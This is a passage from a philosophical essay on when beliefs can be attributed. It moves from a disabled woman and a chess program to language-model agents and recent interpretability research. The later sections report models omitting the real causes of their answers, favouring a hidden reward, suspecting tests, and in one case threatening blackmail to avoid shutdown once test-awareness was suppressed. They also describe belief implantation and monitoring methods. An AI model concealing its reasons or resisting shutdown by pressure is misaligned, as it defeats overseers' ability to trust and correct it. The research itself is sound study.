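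A good score would show that Marie can tell what Ellen likes from her face. A bad score would be harder to interpret, because Marie might have been imagining things, or Ellen's preferences might show in how she moves rather than in her face. But some people with profound disabilities can hardly move, and a woman who doesn't reach for the juice may want it but have arms too weak to reach.

Attributing beliefs to Ellen takes a further test, much like the one used with infants and apes. Marie could move the biscuits from the left-hand cupboard, where Ellen usually finds them, to the right-hand one, sometimes while Ellen is watching and sometimes while she is out. If Ellen went to the left-hand cupboard only when she hadn't seen the move, neither habit nor smell would explain her choices, because habit alone would take her there every time and the smell of the biscuits would take her to the right-hand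 one. We would then have good reason to say that she expects to find the biscuits where she last saw them, and little reason, apart from the quotation account, not to say that she thinks they are there. Place's objection that we have no checks on such a claim would no longer apply, although we couldn't learn from these checks what else Ellen believes about biscuits.

They also work only for choices that Marie can offer repeatedly. The researchers at the O. D. Heck Center cared who was typing because people might act on typed requests about where to live or which medicines to take. Marie can find out which juice Ellen prefers in a week or two, but she can't move Ellen between two homes 20 times. She can arrange a trial stay in the new home and watch how Ellen eats, sleeps and behaves there. Before that stay, Ellen may want neither to move nor to stay where she is, because she may not know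 that moving is possible.

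## A chess program that is said to want to win

Someone losing to a chess computer may say that it wants her queen or thinks its king is safe, much as Marie says Ellen wants to go into the garden. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) made the chess computer his main example of something whose behaviour we can explain and predict by its beliefs and desires. His theory is the main rival to Place's because its test for attributing a belief is whether doing so helps us predict what something will do, regardless of what that thing would say.

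Dennett described three stances for predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to a thing's state, as when we predict that a branch will break under the snow. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, so we can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. From the intentional stance, we work out the thing's goals and information, and predict that it will do whatever is most rational given both.

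### One position, predicted three ways

Suppose a computer is playing White, with a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on b2, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on c3 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn. The pawn on b2 can take the queen, but the rook can also move to e8 and give checkmate, because Black's pawns keep the king from escaping and no black piece can take the rook or block its check.

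Someone who takes the intentional stance can predict the move in a few seconds. They reason that the computer wants to win and can see that moving the rook to e8 wins at once, so it will move the rook there. They need to know about chess but not about computers.

To use the design stance, she has to know how the program works. Suppose it is a simple program that lists White's 23 legal moves and every reply Black could make to each. It scores each resulting position by counting nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn, then subtracting Black's total from White's. Giving checkmate scores 1,000. Each of the other moves gets the lowest score that any of Black's replies would leave, and the program plays the move with the highest score. Taking the queen would leave White with nine points and Black with three, for a score of 6. Moving the rook to e8 gives checkmate and scores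 1,000, so the program will play that.

From the physical stance, she would have to trace the currents through the circuits until a move appeared on the screen. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be "a pointless and herculean labor".

All three methods predict the same move as long as nothing is wrong with the computer. But suppose the programmer forgot to give checkmate a score. Moving the rook to e8 would then score −3, because Black would still have the queen, so the computer would take the queen instead. The design stance predicts this, but the intentional stance does not. Or suppose a faulty memory chip has lost the pawn on h7. According to the computer's record, the king could escape to h7, so the computer would again take the queen. Only someone who had examined the chip could have predicted this. The computer's opponent could say afterwards that it thought h7 was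 empty, and Dennett allowed for such misinformation, but the opponent could not have used the intentional stance to predict the error.

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Dennett therefore thought that a human opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to play it. More generally, he held that the intentional stance is useful when we have reason to think something is well designed for its goals and doubt that we could practically predict it from the design or physical stance.

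Today's best chess programs play so much better than people that a human opponent often can't work out the program's most rational move. The opponent can still predict that the program will win. Bennett mentions a similar prediction about a hunting animal, "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which is useful even though it doesn't specify how.

### What speech adds on Dennett's account

Dennett's condition does not require speech. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go. Dennett remarked that some of the systems we can predict this way can't talk, just as some can't fly or swim.

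Dennett thought that when something can talk, what it says is normally our best guide to what it believes. But he pointed out that an answer is evidence of a belief only if we also assume something about what the speaker wants. If a man standing under a tree in the rain believes it will shelter him, his standing there suggests that he wants to stay dry. We can ask him whether he believes this, but his "yes" is evidence that he does only if he wants to tell us the truth. Further questions would raise the same difficulty. Dennett thought we escape it only by assuming that people generally believe and want what they ought to in their circumstances, and generally say what they believe.

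This weakens the contrast Place drew between adults and animals. Place said that we can check what we attribute to an adult against what she says. If Dennett is right, that check depends on the same assumption of rationality that we make about the mouse. It is still valuable, because she can answer many questions, but it isn't a different kind of evidence.

In 1971 Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs, since we could call them "belief-analogues" and make the same predictions. That position is compatible with Place's theory, because someone could use the intentional stance to beat the computer and still hold that "believes" quotes what a believer would say. "True Believers" (1981) is harder to reconcile with Place, because it argues that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is thereby a believer.

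### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy defended a similar view in "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979). He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. On this view, even a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. It has no other beliefs, including any about its own beliefs. McCarthy admitted that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it, but he thought such a simple case made it clearer what ascribing a belief involves.

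Many philosophers thought this proved too much. John Searle replied in 1980 that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, that the study of the mind starts from such facts, and that any theory that implies otherwise must be false. Most people would agree, but his reply doesn't explain what a thermostat lacks.

Dennett's condition seems to exclude thermostats, because anyone who knows how one works can predict its behaviour without mentioning beliefs. But he was willing to take the intentional stance towards them anyway. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, objected that Dennett often wrote as if we could adopt the stance whenever we liked. At other times Dennett justified it by our ignorance of the mechanism. Bennett wanted a reason for adopting the stance that would still hold if we knew all the chemistry.

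In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett held that explaining an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and wants is legitimate if this groups together acts that no single mechanical description covers. He called this the unity condition. A dog that tracks the cat to the right tree by sound one day and by scent the next meets the condition. A thermostat doesn't, because a single mechanical description covers what it does. We can say that it tries to keep the room close to 68 degrees, or that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. The second description covers everything the first does, so Bennett held that the first is false and the second should replace it.

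Bennett also asked us to imagine discovering that one simple mechanism links a fly's position to the movement of a chameleon's tongue. He expected people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" Davidson objected that a creature could then lose its beliefs because of something we discovered. Bennett replied that it matters whether there is a single mechanism, not whether we know about it.

The chess program meets Bennett's condition much better than the thermostat does, and the condition doesn't rule out machines as such. The positions in which the program can give checkmate have no single arrangement of pieces in common, and it may do so by moving a rook, a knight or a pawn. "It gives checkmate when it can" covers all these cases. The program chooses every move by listing moves and scoring them according to what each would lead to. Someone might object that this is a single procedure, but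 it is more like acting on a belief than closing a switch is. Bennett treated the condition as a matter of degree, and our simple program seems to fall somewhere in the middle.

In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett added that what a machine wants depends on what its owners want it for, and what an animal wants depends on what natural selection favoured. Bennett answered that people explained animals' behaviour by their wants for centuries before anyone thought of natural selection, and that what counts is how a thing behaves, and would behave, in different surroundings. Bennett seems to be right about the chess computer too. If a collector bought it only for its handsome case, it would still play the rook to e8, and we would still predict that move in the same way.

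### Place and Dennett on Skinner

Dennett and Place argued directly about behaviourism, and Dennett had already criticised Skinner in 1971. Suppose someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the training had linked a stimulus to certain bodily movements, the mouse would take four steps and jab its nose into empty air, but we expect it to take a fifth step. Dennett thought Skinner's experiments worked because the box left the animal only one sensible thing to do, so a prediction based on what it wanted and believed looked like a law about movements.

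In "Skinner Skinned" (1978), Dennett discussed a man who hands over his wallet the first time he is mugged. Past consequences can't have strengthened this act, so Skinner would have to say that it belongs to some more general kind of behaviour that they have strengthened. Dennett argued that we can't say what kind without mentioning what the man believes and wants. But he agreed with Skinner that explanations by belief and desire take rationality for granted, so they can't be the foundation of psychology.

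Place answered Dennett in "Skinner Re-Skinned" (1987), arguing that Skinner's real objection to mentalistic explanations was that they refer to dispositions. Dennett had considered two arguments on Skinner's behalf, one based on Molière's doctor and his "dormitive power" and the other on intentionality. Place thought both were objections to using dispositions in scientific explanations. But every causal explanation needs dispositions, so neither argument gave Dennett a good reason to side with Skinner against mentalism. Skinner's own explanations need them too because, as Thomas Place explains his father's point, an animal with a certain chance of responding in given conditions is in a dispositional state.

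Place concluded that mentalistic terms are objectionable only when they presuppose rule-governed behaviour and we apply them to contingency-shaped behaviour. The man with the wallet can tell himself that the mugger will shoot if he refuses, so his behaviour is rule-governed and Place would accept explaining it by what he believes. The mouse can't tell itself anything about the bar, so Place would object to explaining its behaviour in the same way.

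Dennett replied in *Skinner Placed* (1987), and he and Place then each wrote a further response. According to Place, they largely agreed about what was wrong with Skinner's reasons for rejecting mentalism, but still disagreed about what mentalism is and whether science ever has to avoid it. Place thought that if he was right, Skinner's analysis of behaviour could stand more or less unchanged and only needed better reasons, but if Dennett was right, the analysis had to be rejected too.

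The mouse's fifth step helps Dennett, but not decisively, because Skinner could count any way of lowering the bar as the same response. The rats that pressed less after the pellets had made them ill are a greater difficulty for Place, because their behaviour fits neither of Skinner's categories. Place later conceded something close to this in an email of October 1999, where he wrote that animals solve problems without verbal rules, and that this clearly involves more than past consequences shaping what they do. He attributed the difference to consciousness, which he thought dealt with problems identified by an automatic system in the brain that he called the "zombie-within". His 1987 objection leaves open whether to explain such problem-solving by beliefs.

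### Which computers seem to have beliefs

A chess program doesn't fit neatly into Skinner's categories either. In *What Went Wrong?*, Place (1988) suggested that computer scientists describe digital computers in mentalistic terms because these machines quickly do the kind of calculation that people do slowly when they follow rules. Our simple program fits this description, since a patient person could follow the same steps with a pencil.

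Place expected such descriptions to fit less well with parallel distributed processors, as neural networks were once called. These were designed for tasks that people learn by practice, such as telling shapes apart. He hoped their arrival would help restore behaviour analysis to its rightful standing.

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a chess program that provides something like a test. It started with only the rules and trained a neural network by playing against itself. Its wins and losses shaped how it evaluated positions, much as consequences shape a habit, although it also searched ahead. Chess writers described what it wanted and planned, as they had with older programs. How a program came to play well seems to matter little to people who have to predict what it will do. Place could reply that these writers are speaking loosely, but he could have said the same about the older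 programs.

### A behaviourist who keeps beliefs

Foxall (2008), in *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, proposed a way for behaviourists to use the language that Skinner had avoided. He thought that Skinner's behaviourism was good at predicting and influencing what people do, but couldn't fully explain it. He wanted behaviourists to continue their experiments unchanged. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Oedipus meant to marry Jocasta but didn't mean to marry his mother, because he didn't know that Jocasta was his mother. A description of the wedding that lets us swap "Jocasta" and "his mother" leaves out what the event meant to Oedipus.

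Foxall thought behaviourists need intentional language to explain what a person does, and not just how behaviour varies with its surroundings. He thought they also need it to explain why behaviour continues across different times and places, and to limit their interpretations outside the laboratory, where different histories could have led to the same act. For example, Ruth might catch an early train because employers have rewarded her for punctuality or because a teacher once punished her for being late. A behaviourist who doesn't know her history can only assume that some suitable one exists, which Foxall called unscientific. He added that some behaviourists, including Lowe, had already gone beyond Skinner in practice. Lowe had compared how infants and older children responded to timed rewards, and thought explaining verbal behaviour would inevitably involve private events.

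But we can invent a belief for Ruth as easily as we can invent a history for her. Foxall's proposal limits our interpretations only if something also limits which beliefs we can attribute to her, such as what she has seen and what she does when her wants change. His view also doesn't support attributing beliefs to a chess program, because he wanted to capture what events mean to the people involved, and we have no reason to think that checkmate means anything to the program.

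### Whether predicting a move explains it

Foxall looked to behaviourism for prediction and to intentional language for explanation. Dennett had said almost the opposite in 1971. He bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. His prediction assumes only that they can get the right answer and want to. It would also hold for any Martians we could talk to, so we learn nothing from its success about how a mathematician's brain works. Dennett compared using such predictions in psychology to a loan of intelligence. A theorist who says that one part of the brain sends a message to another has assumed that the second part can understand it. To repay the loan, she has to describe parts that do the same job without understanding anything.

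Dennett is right that "it wanted to win" doesn't explain how a machine can play chess. But that explanation may still tell us why the machine moved its rook instead of taking the queen. Place had drawn the same distinction between explaining why one man dozed after supper and explaining how opium works.

Someone may predict a chess program's move correctly but explain it wrongly. Many programs play their opening moves from a stored list. An opponent may predict one of these moves because she thinks the program wants to control the centre of the board, when it is only following the list. If a programmer changed how highly the program valued the centre, it would still make the same move, just as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer wants.

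We can test our rook move in the same way. If the programmer reduced the score for giving checkmate from 1,000 to zero and changed nothing else, the computer would take the queen instead. So the value it gives to checkmate causes it to move the rook, and "because it wanted to win" is at least a rough description of a real cause. Nobody can change what Ruth wants or is disposed to say while leaving everything else the same.

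The program meets none of Place's three conditions. It fails the first because it can't assert anything, answer a question or make a request. When the screen shows "Re8", the computer is making its move, not announcing that it intends to. It fails the second because the computer would say nothing about its aims. Place accepted that someone can follow an instruction without saying anything, but this doesn't cover the computer. Although programmers call lines of code instructions, the computer doesn't understand them as commands and then obey them, any more than a music box understands the pins on its cylinder. The program fails the third condition because the computer never had a disposition to speak, so its move can't have depended on one.

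Place stated the conditions only for living organisms, and he never said useful predictions depend on them. So he could accept everything Dennett showed about predicting the computer and still say it has no beliefs. He would find it harder to say why it doesn't want to win. In 1999 he described wanting something as mainly a disposition to stop striving once one has it. The program tries one line of attack after another until it gives checkmate, and then it stops. Place could answer that this isn't really striving, because the computer feels no effort or satisfaction, but that would be a reason to require feeling rather than speech.

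## A language model that gives reasons for what it does

The chess program fails Place's conditions because it can't talk, but a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces almost nothing but talk. Given some text, the model calculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. Engineers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge amount of human writing, adjusting the billions of numbers inside it when it predicts badly. Then they train it to answer as a helpful assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. To make it an agent, they connect it to software that carries out the commands it writes, such as a command to search a timetable or buy a ticket. The software adds the result to the text, and the model continues from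 there.

Suppose Ruth leaves her travel bookings to such an agent. It looks up Monday's trains, finds that the 7.20 is cancelled, and buys her a ticket for the 6.52. When she asks why, it answers that the 7.20 isn't running and that she has to be at a meeting by nine. Ruth would have given the same explanation if she had chosen the train herself.

Place's wording excludes the agent, because it isn't an adult human being, but his objections to crediting a dog with beliefs don't obviously apply to it. The agent makes statements, answers questions, asks Ruth whether she minds an early start, announces what it will do next and follows her instructions. We can also check what we attribute to it against everything it has written.

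The way language models learn to talk supports Place's comparison with learning tennis. A model becomes fluent through practice and correction, without being taught rules of grammar, so stated rules aren't necessary for fluency. This is weak evidence about children, who hear far less language than a model reads and may need the inborn help that Chomsky thought they had.

### Whether the agent asserts anything

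In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. If an actor playing a station announcer says that the 7.20 is cancelled, she isn't asserting anything about trains. She still has her own beliefs about trains, but Shanahan and colleagues thought there was nothing like this behind a chatbot's character, since the model can play many characters and none of them is its own voice. Place said that people who credit dogs with beliefs invent a speaker. On the role-play view, people who credit a model with beliefs do the same, although a model, unlike a dog, does produce words.

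Role play explains why a chatbot can argue for opposite views in two conversations. It is a less convincing explanation of Ruth's agent, which spent her money on a real ticket. Shanahan and colleagues themselves warned that an agent playing a character who wants to survive could do as much harm as a person who really wants to survive. If a role controls everything an agent does, it is hard to say what the agent would do differently if it had the character's beliefs.

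In 2024 Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne took a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. People rely on chatbots' answers and challenge them when they seem wrong, which suggests that the answers are assertions. But many philosophers think that someone who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could. Williams and Bayne rejected the views that a chatbot only speaks on someone else's behalf and that we merely pretend it asserts things. They compared it to a young child, whose early statements serve some of the functions of assertions before she can take responsibility for them as an adult would. They called such statements proto-assertions. Place also treated children who are learning to talk as a borderline case.

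Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They began with observable behaviour, such as a chatbot answering questions and making suggestions. They argued that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. They also rejected the reply that a model is "just" predicting tokens, because a description of how something works at a low level doesn't rule out a description of what it knows. That seems right, since a description of Ruth's neurons doesn't rule out her having beliefs. But their argument depends mostly on its first step, from answering questions to knowing something. A departure board also answers questions about trains, in a sense, and knows nothing. The best reason for treating the model differently is probably that it can answer so many kinds of question and use the answers to do so many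 things.

In a 2024 paper, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued that language models have internal representations of the world, but thought it unclear whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

If asserting that the 7.20 is cancelled means intending to make Ruth believe it, we can't use the agent's assertions to find out whether it has intentions, because calling them assertions already assumes that it does. Place wanted to avoid this circle by describing speech as Skinner did. That description fits a language model unusually well, because people's ratings strengthened some of its answers and weakened others. So Place could have accepted that the agent meets the first condition, except that it isn't human.

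### Whether there is one thing it would say

Shanahan and colleagues illustrated their view with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, which suggests that it had not settled on one when it said it had.

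Ruth's agent does better, because the cancellation is in the text it is using. If she generated its explanation a hundred times, almost every version would probably mention the 7.20. So a model can meet the second condition on one subject and fail it on another.

Early models also changed their answers for bad reasons. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a question's layout, such as its spacing, could change a Llama model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. In the same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models whether they were sure of their answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. These models are long out of date, but the second result points to a lasting difficulty. If people's ratings have trained a model to agree with them, its answer to a displeased user is poor evidence of what it believes, much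 like the sentences that Catania's students wrote for points.

In another 2024 paper, Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for treating something inside a model as a belief. It should be accurate on subjects the model is in a position to know about. It should be coherent, so that if it marks a sentence as true, it marks the sentence's negation as false. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its answers. The pair had earlier shown that some methods for reading beliefs out of a model failed when a sentence contained "not". Place's second condition doesn't require coherence or use, so someone could meet it by reliably repeating a sentence she had never applied to anything.

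Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models merely repeat what researchers teach them. They taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. In the most successful method, another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the false fact for granted, and the researchers trained Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this training with telling the model the fact in a carefully written prompt.

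Both methods affected more than the model's answers about cakes. Llama used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. But the methods gave different results when the false fact was challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and they had another model argue with it for four rounds. The prompted model often gave up the false fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model of it.

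Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Its answers depended on how they asked, as with Pierre and his two names for London. It seems better to call this an in-between case, like Juliet's, than to treat either answer as the model's real belief.

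Slocum and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and it kept its implanted beliefs about as often as it did without the extra reasoning. In one case it wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F.

They also examined the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple formulas trained to sort that activity into "true" and "false". Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted facts as true. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller Llama model to find any difference, picked out most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers pointed out that a difference doesn't have to mean the model disbelieves the facts. The invented documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that.

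So the depth of an implanted belief depended on the fact and on how the model had acquired it. Prompts may always be the weaker method. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model in advance to believe whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned those facts when someone disputed them over several turns. Ruth's agent learned about the cancellation from text in its context, so it might drop the claim if she insisted that the 7.20 was running. That would sometimes be right, because she may have seen a newer timetable.

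### Causes that the model leaves out

Ruth can test her agent's explanation more thoroughly than her colleague could test hers. She can rerun the agent on the same text with only the line about the 7.20 changed, and do this many times because the agent picks tokens partly at random. If it still buys the 6.52 just as often, the cancellation probably wasn't the reason, unless the agent had a second reason for choosing that train.

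Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used this method in 2025 to study reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. People did about as badly in Maier's experiment with the swinging cord.

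A model can leave out a cause of its answer without giving a false reason, and the reasoning it does write may still affect the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and others at Anthropic cut models' written reasoning short or put mistakes into it. On some tasks the answer often changed, so the reasoning was helping to produce it. On others the answer hardly ever changed, so the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

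Newer models also leave out causes of their behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a formula to its instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on the exact prompt, but in this set-up the formula clearly caused the even answers.

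In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a calculator tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Anyone reading its reply would have thought that 491 came from the tool. A separate analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

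A model can also describe a method that it didn't use. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding six and nine and carrying the one. It had probably learned this explanation from texts in which people explain addition, and learned to add in a different way.

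This problem may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The less a model needs to write down, the more it can do for reasons that its text doesn't show. Models differ in how often they disclose their reasons, but omissions have turned up in models from different companies over several years.

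### Changing what a model is ready to say

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes something close to removing Claude's readiness to say a particular thing while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Nobody can do this with Ruth's readiness to say that the train is cancelled. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They calculated how much a tiny change at one stage of the network would alter the final stage, from which the model produces its next token, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. The averaging separates a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever the model is doing in one particular text. This method comes close to measuring a disposition to speak, the kind of disposition that Place's account of belief relies on.

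The researchers then changed these patterns. They asked Claude to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" was active as Claude worked out the answer, 8, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

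In a further experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French":

| Task | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

In the first two tasks, what Claude was ready to say affected what it did, even on the stricter reading of Place's third condition, which keeps everything else the same. In the third task, Claude could have said that it was writing in Spanish, but it would have kept writing in Spanish whether or not it was ready to say so, much as a person who has opened a sticking door for years pulls hard whatever she would say about it. When the researchers suppressed all such patterns, Claude could still write fluently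 and pick facts out of a passage, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps.

These results don't quite show that words came first. The pattern for "spider" may be Claude's way of representing spiders, which it uses both to talk about them and to count their legs. If so, changing the pattern changes the thought as well as the readiness to speak. Place might have expected this, since he didn't think of a disposition as a separate, removable part, but it fits Fodor's view at least as well. The patterns also stand for single words, whereas a belief that the 7.20 is cancelled needs something like a sentence.

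In the most direct test of the third condition, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They didn't train how it behaved when nobody interrupted, but that behaviour improved too. Most of the improvement disappeared when they suppressed the patterns that the training had added. It is as if teaching the woman with the umbrella what to say to a neighbour at the door affected whether she carried it on days when she met nobody.

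The same method can find a cause that a model hasn't mentioned. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail. But patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. So its good behaviour may have depended partly on believing that the situation was a test.

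The patterns also give some evidence about role play. Before Anthropic trained the model to be an assistant, they mostly followed whatever would help to predict the text. Afterwards, when a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medicine without realising the danger, patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared while the model was still reading. When the trained model plays another character, patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear at the start of each turn. If the model marks other roles as fiction but not the assistant, then the assistant is more plausibly a speaker than a character, even though Shanahan and colleagues could say it is just the role the model has practised most.

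All these experiments come from Anthropic and mainly concern its own models. The company has released its code, so outsiders can now repeat the experiments and try the method on open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version of the method that shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Asking a model about itself

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether language models have self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, which requires doing better than an outsider's guess. They trained one model to predict its own answers to various questions, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same records. The first model predicted better, even when the second was more capable. It had this advantage only on simple tasks, such as predicting one feature of a short answer.

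In 2025 Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights, such as giving natural light more importance than quiet. Nobody told the models the weights, but the weights they reported matched their choices fairly well, and practice made the reports more accurate. As with the people who described how they had chosen rental homes, this shows that reports can be accurate when a choice depends on things the chooser can name. It doesn't show that the models used the reported weights to choose.

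In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected the pattern of activity for a concept into several Claude models and asked whether they detected an unusual thought. The best of them, Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. This ability varied greatly between models.

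Lindsey also tried a test similar to the card trick with photographs. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. The reason was false, since Lindsey had supplied the word, but Claude was apparently checking the word against its own earlier activity, which an outsider reading the conversation couldn't have done.

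In experiments Anthropic ran in 2026, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The internal pattern for "soccer" was active just before Claude answered "soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. So the report came from the internal activity, but the experiments don't show whether a model playing twenty questions has an object in mind from the start, because it could choose one just before it has to name it.

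### Turning activity into sentences

Researchers have also translated a model's internal activity into English to look for information that its output leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a method that uses two further copies of the model. One copy receives the activations, the numbers inside the original model at one point in a text, and describes them in words. The other reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, and the reconstructions eventually accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

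In the experiment with odd and even numbers, according to the descriptions, the model knew that even numbers would earn a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which is good evidence that the descriptions had identified a cause of its choices. A similar change to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

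The descriptions also suggest that models often suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16 per cent of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding and on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known programming benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. In another study, researchers had given a model a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An investigator who had the descriptions, but not the data that had caused the motive, identified it 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent without the descriptions.

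Individual descriptions are often wrong. They mention phrases that appear nowhere in the text, or name a particular king when the text is only about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated from one token to the next were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about what the model suspects is true.

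A close reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that it rose in three open models as their reconstructions improved. More worryingly, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that when training with Qwen2.5-7B started from implausible descriptions, the pair reconstructed activations nearly as well as usual, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The two copies can evidently use sentences as a code whether or not the sentences are true.

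A translator might also ignore the activations and reword the text near them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests translators on models that hint at a secret word but never write it. Several of these models receive the same message, so a translator can't tell from the message which word each model has. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a related method has recovered secrets that appeared nowhere in a model's conversation. But an explanation may still come partly from the translator's own processing.

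These translations aren't the model's own testimony, even when a copy of the model produces them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes one shared translator that explains several families of model about as well as the models explain themselves. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a small separate model read the activations of larger models better than their own matched translators did. So a good translation may show what a model's activity contains, but it doesn't show what the model would say, which is what Place's second condition concerns. Lindsey writes that inspecting activity directly is becoming more urgent, because models may put less of their thinking into words.

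Translations are especially useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. One of these messages mentioned vodka, which seemed a likely cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The translations suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker well before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.
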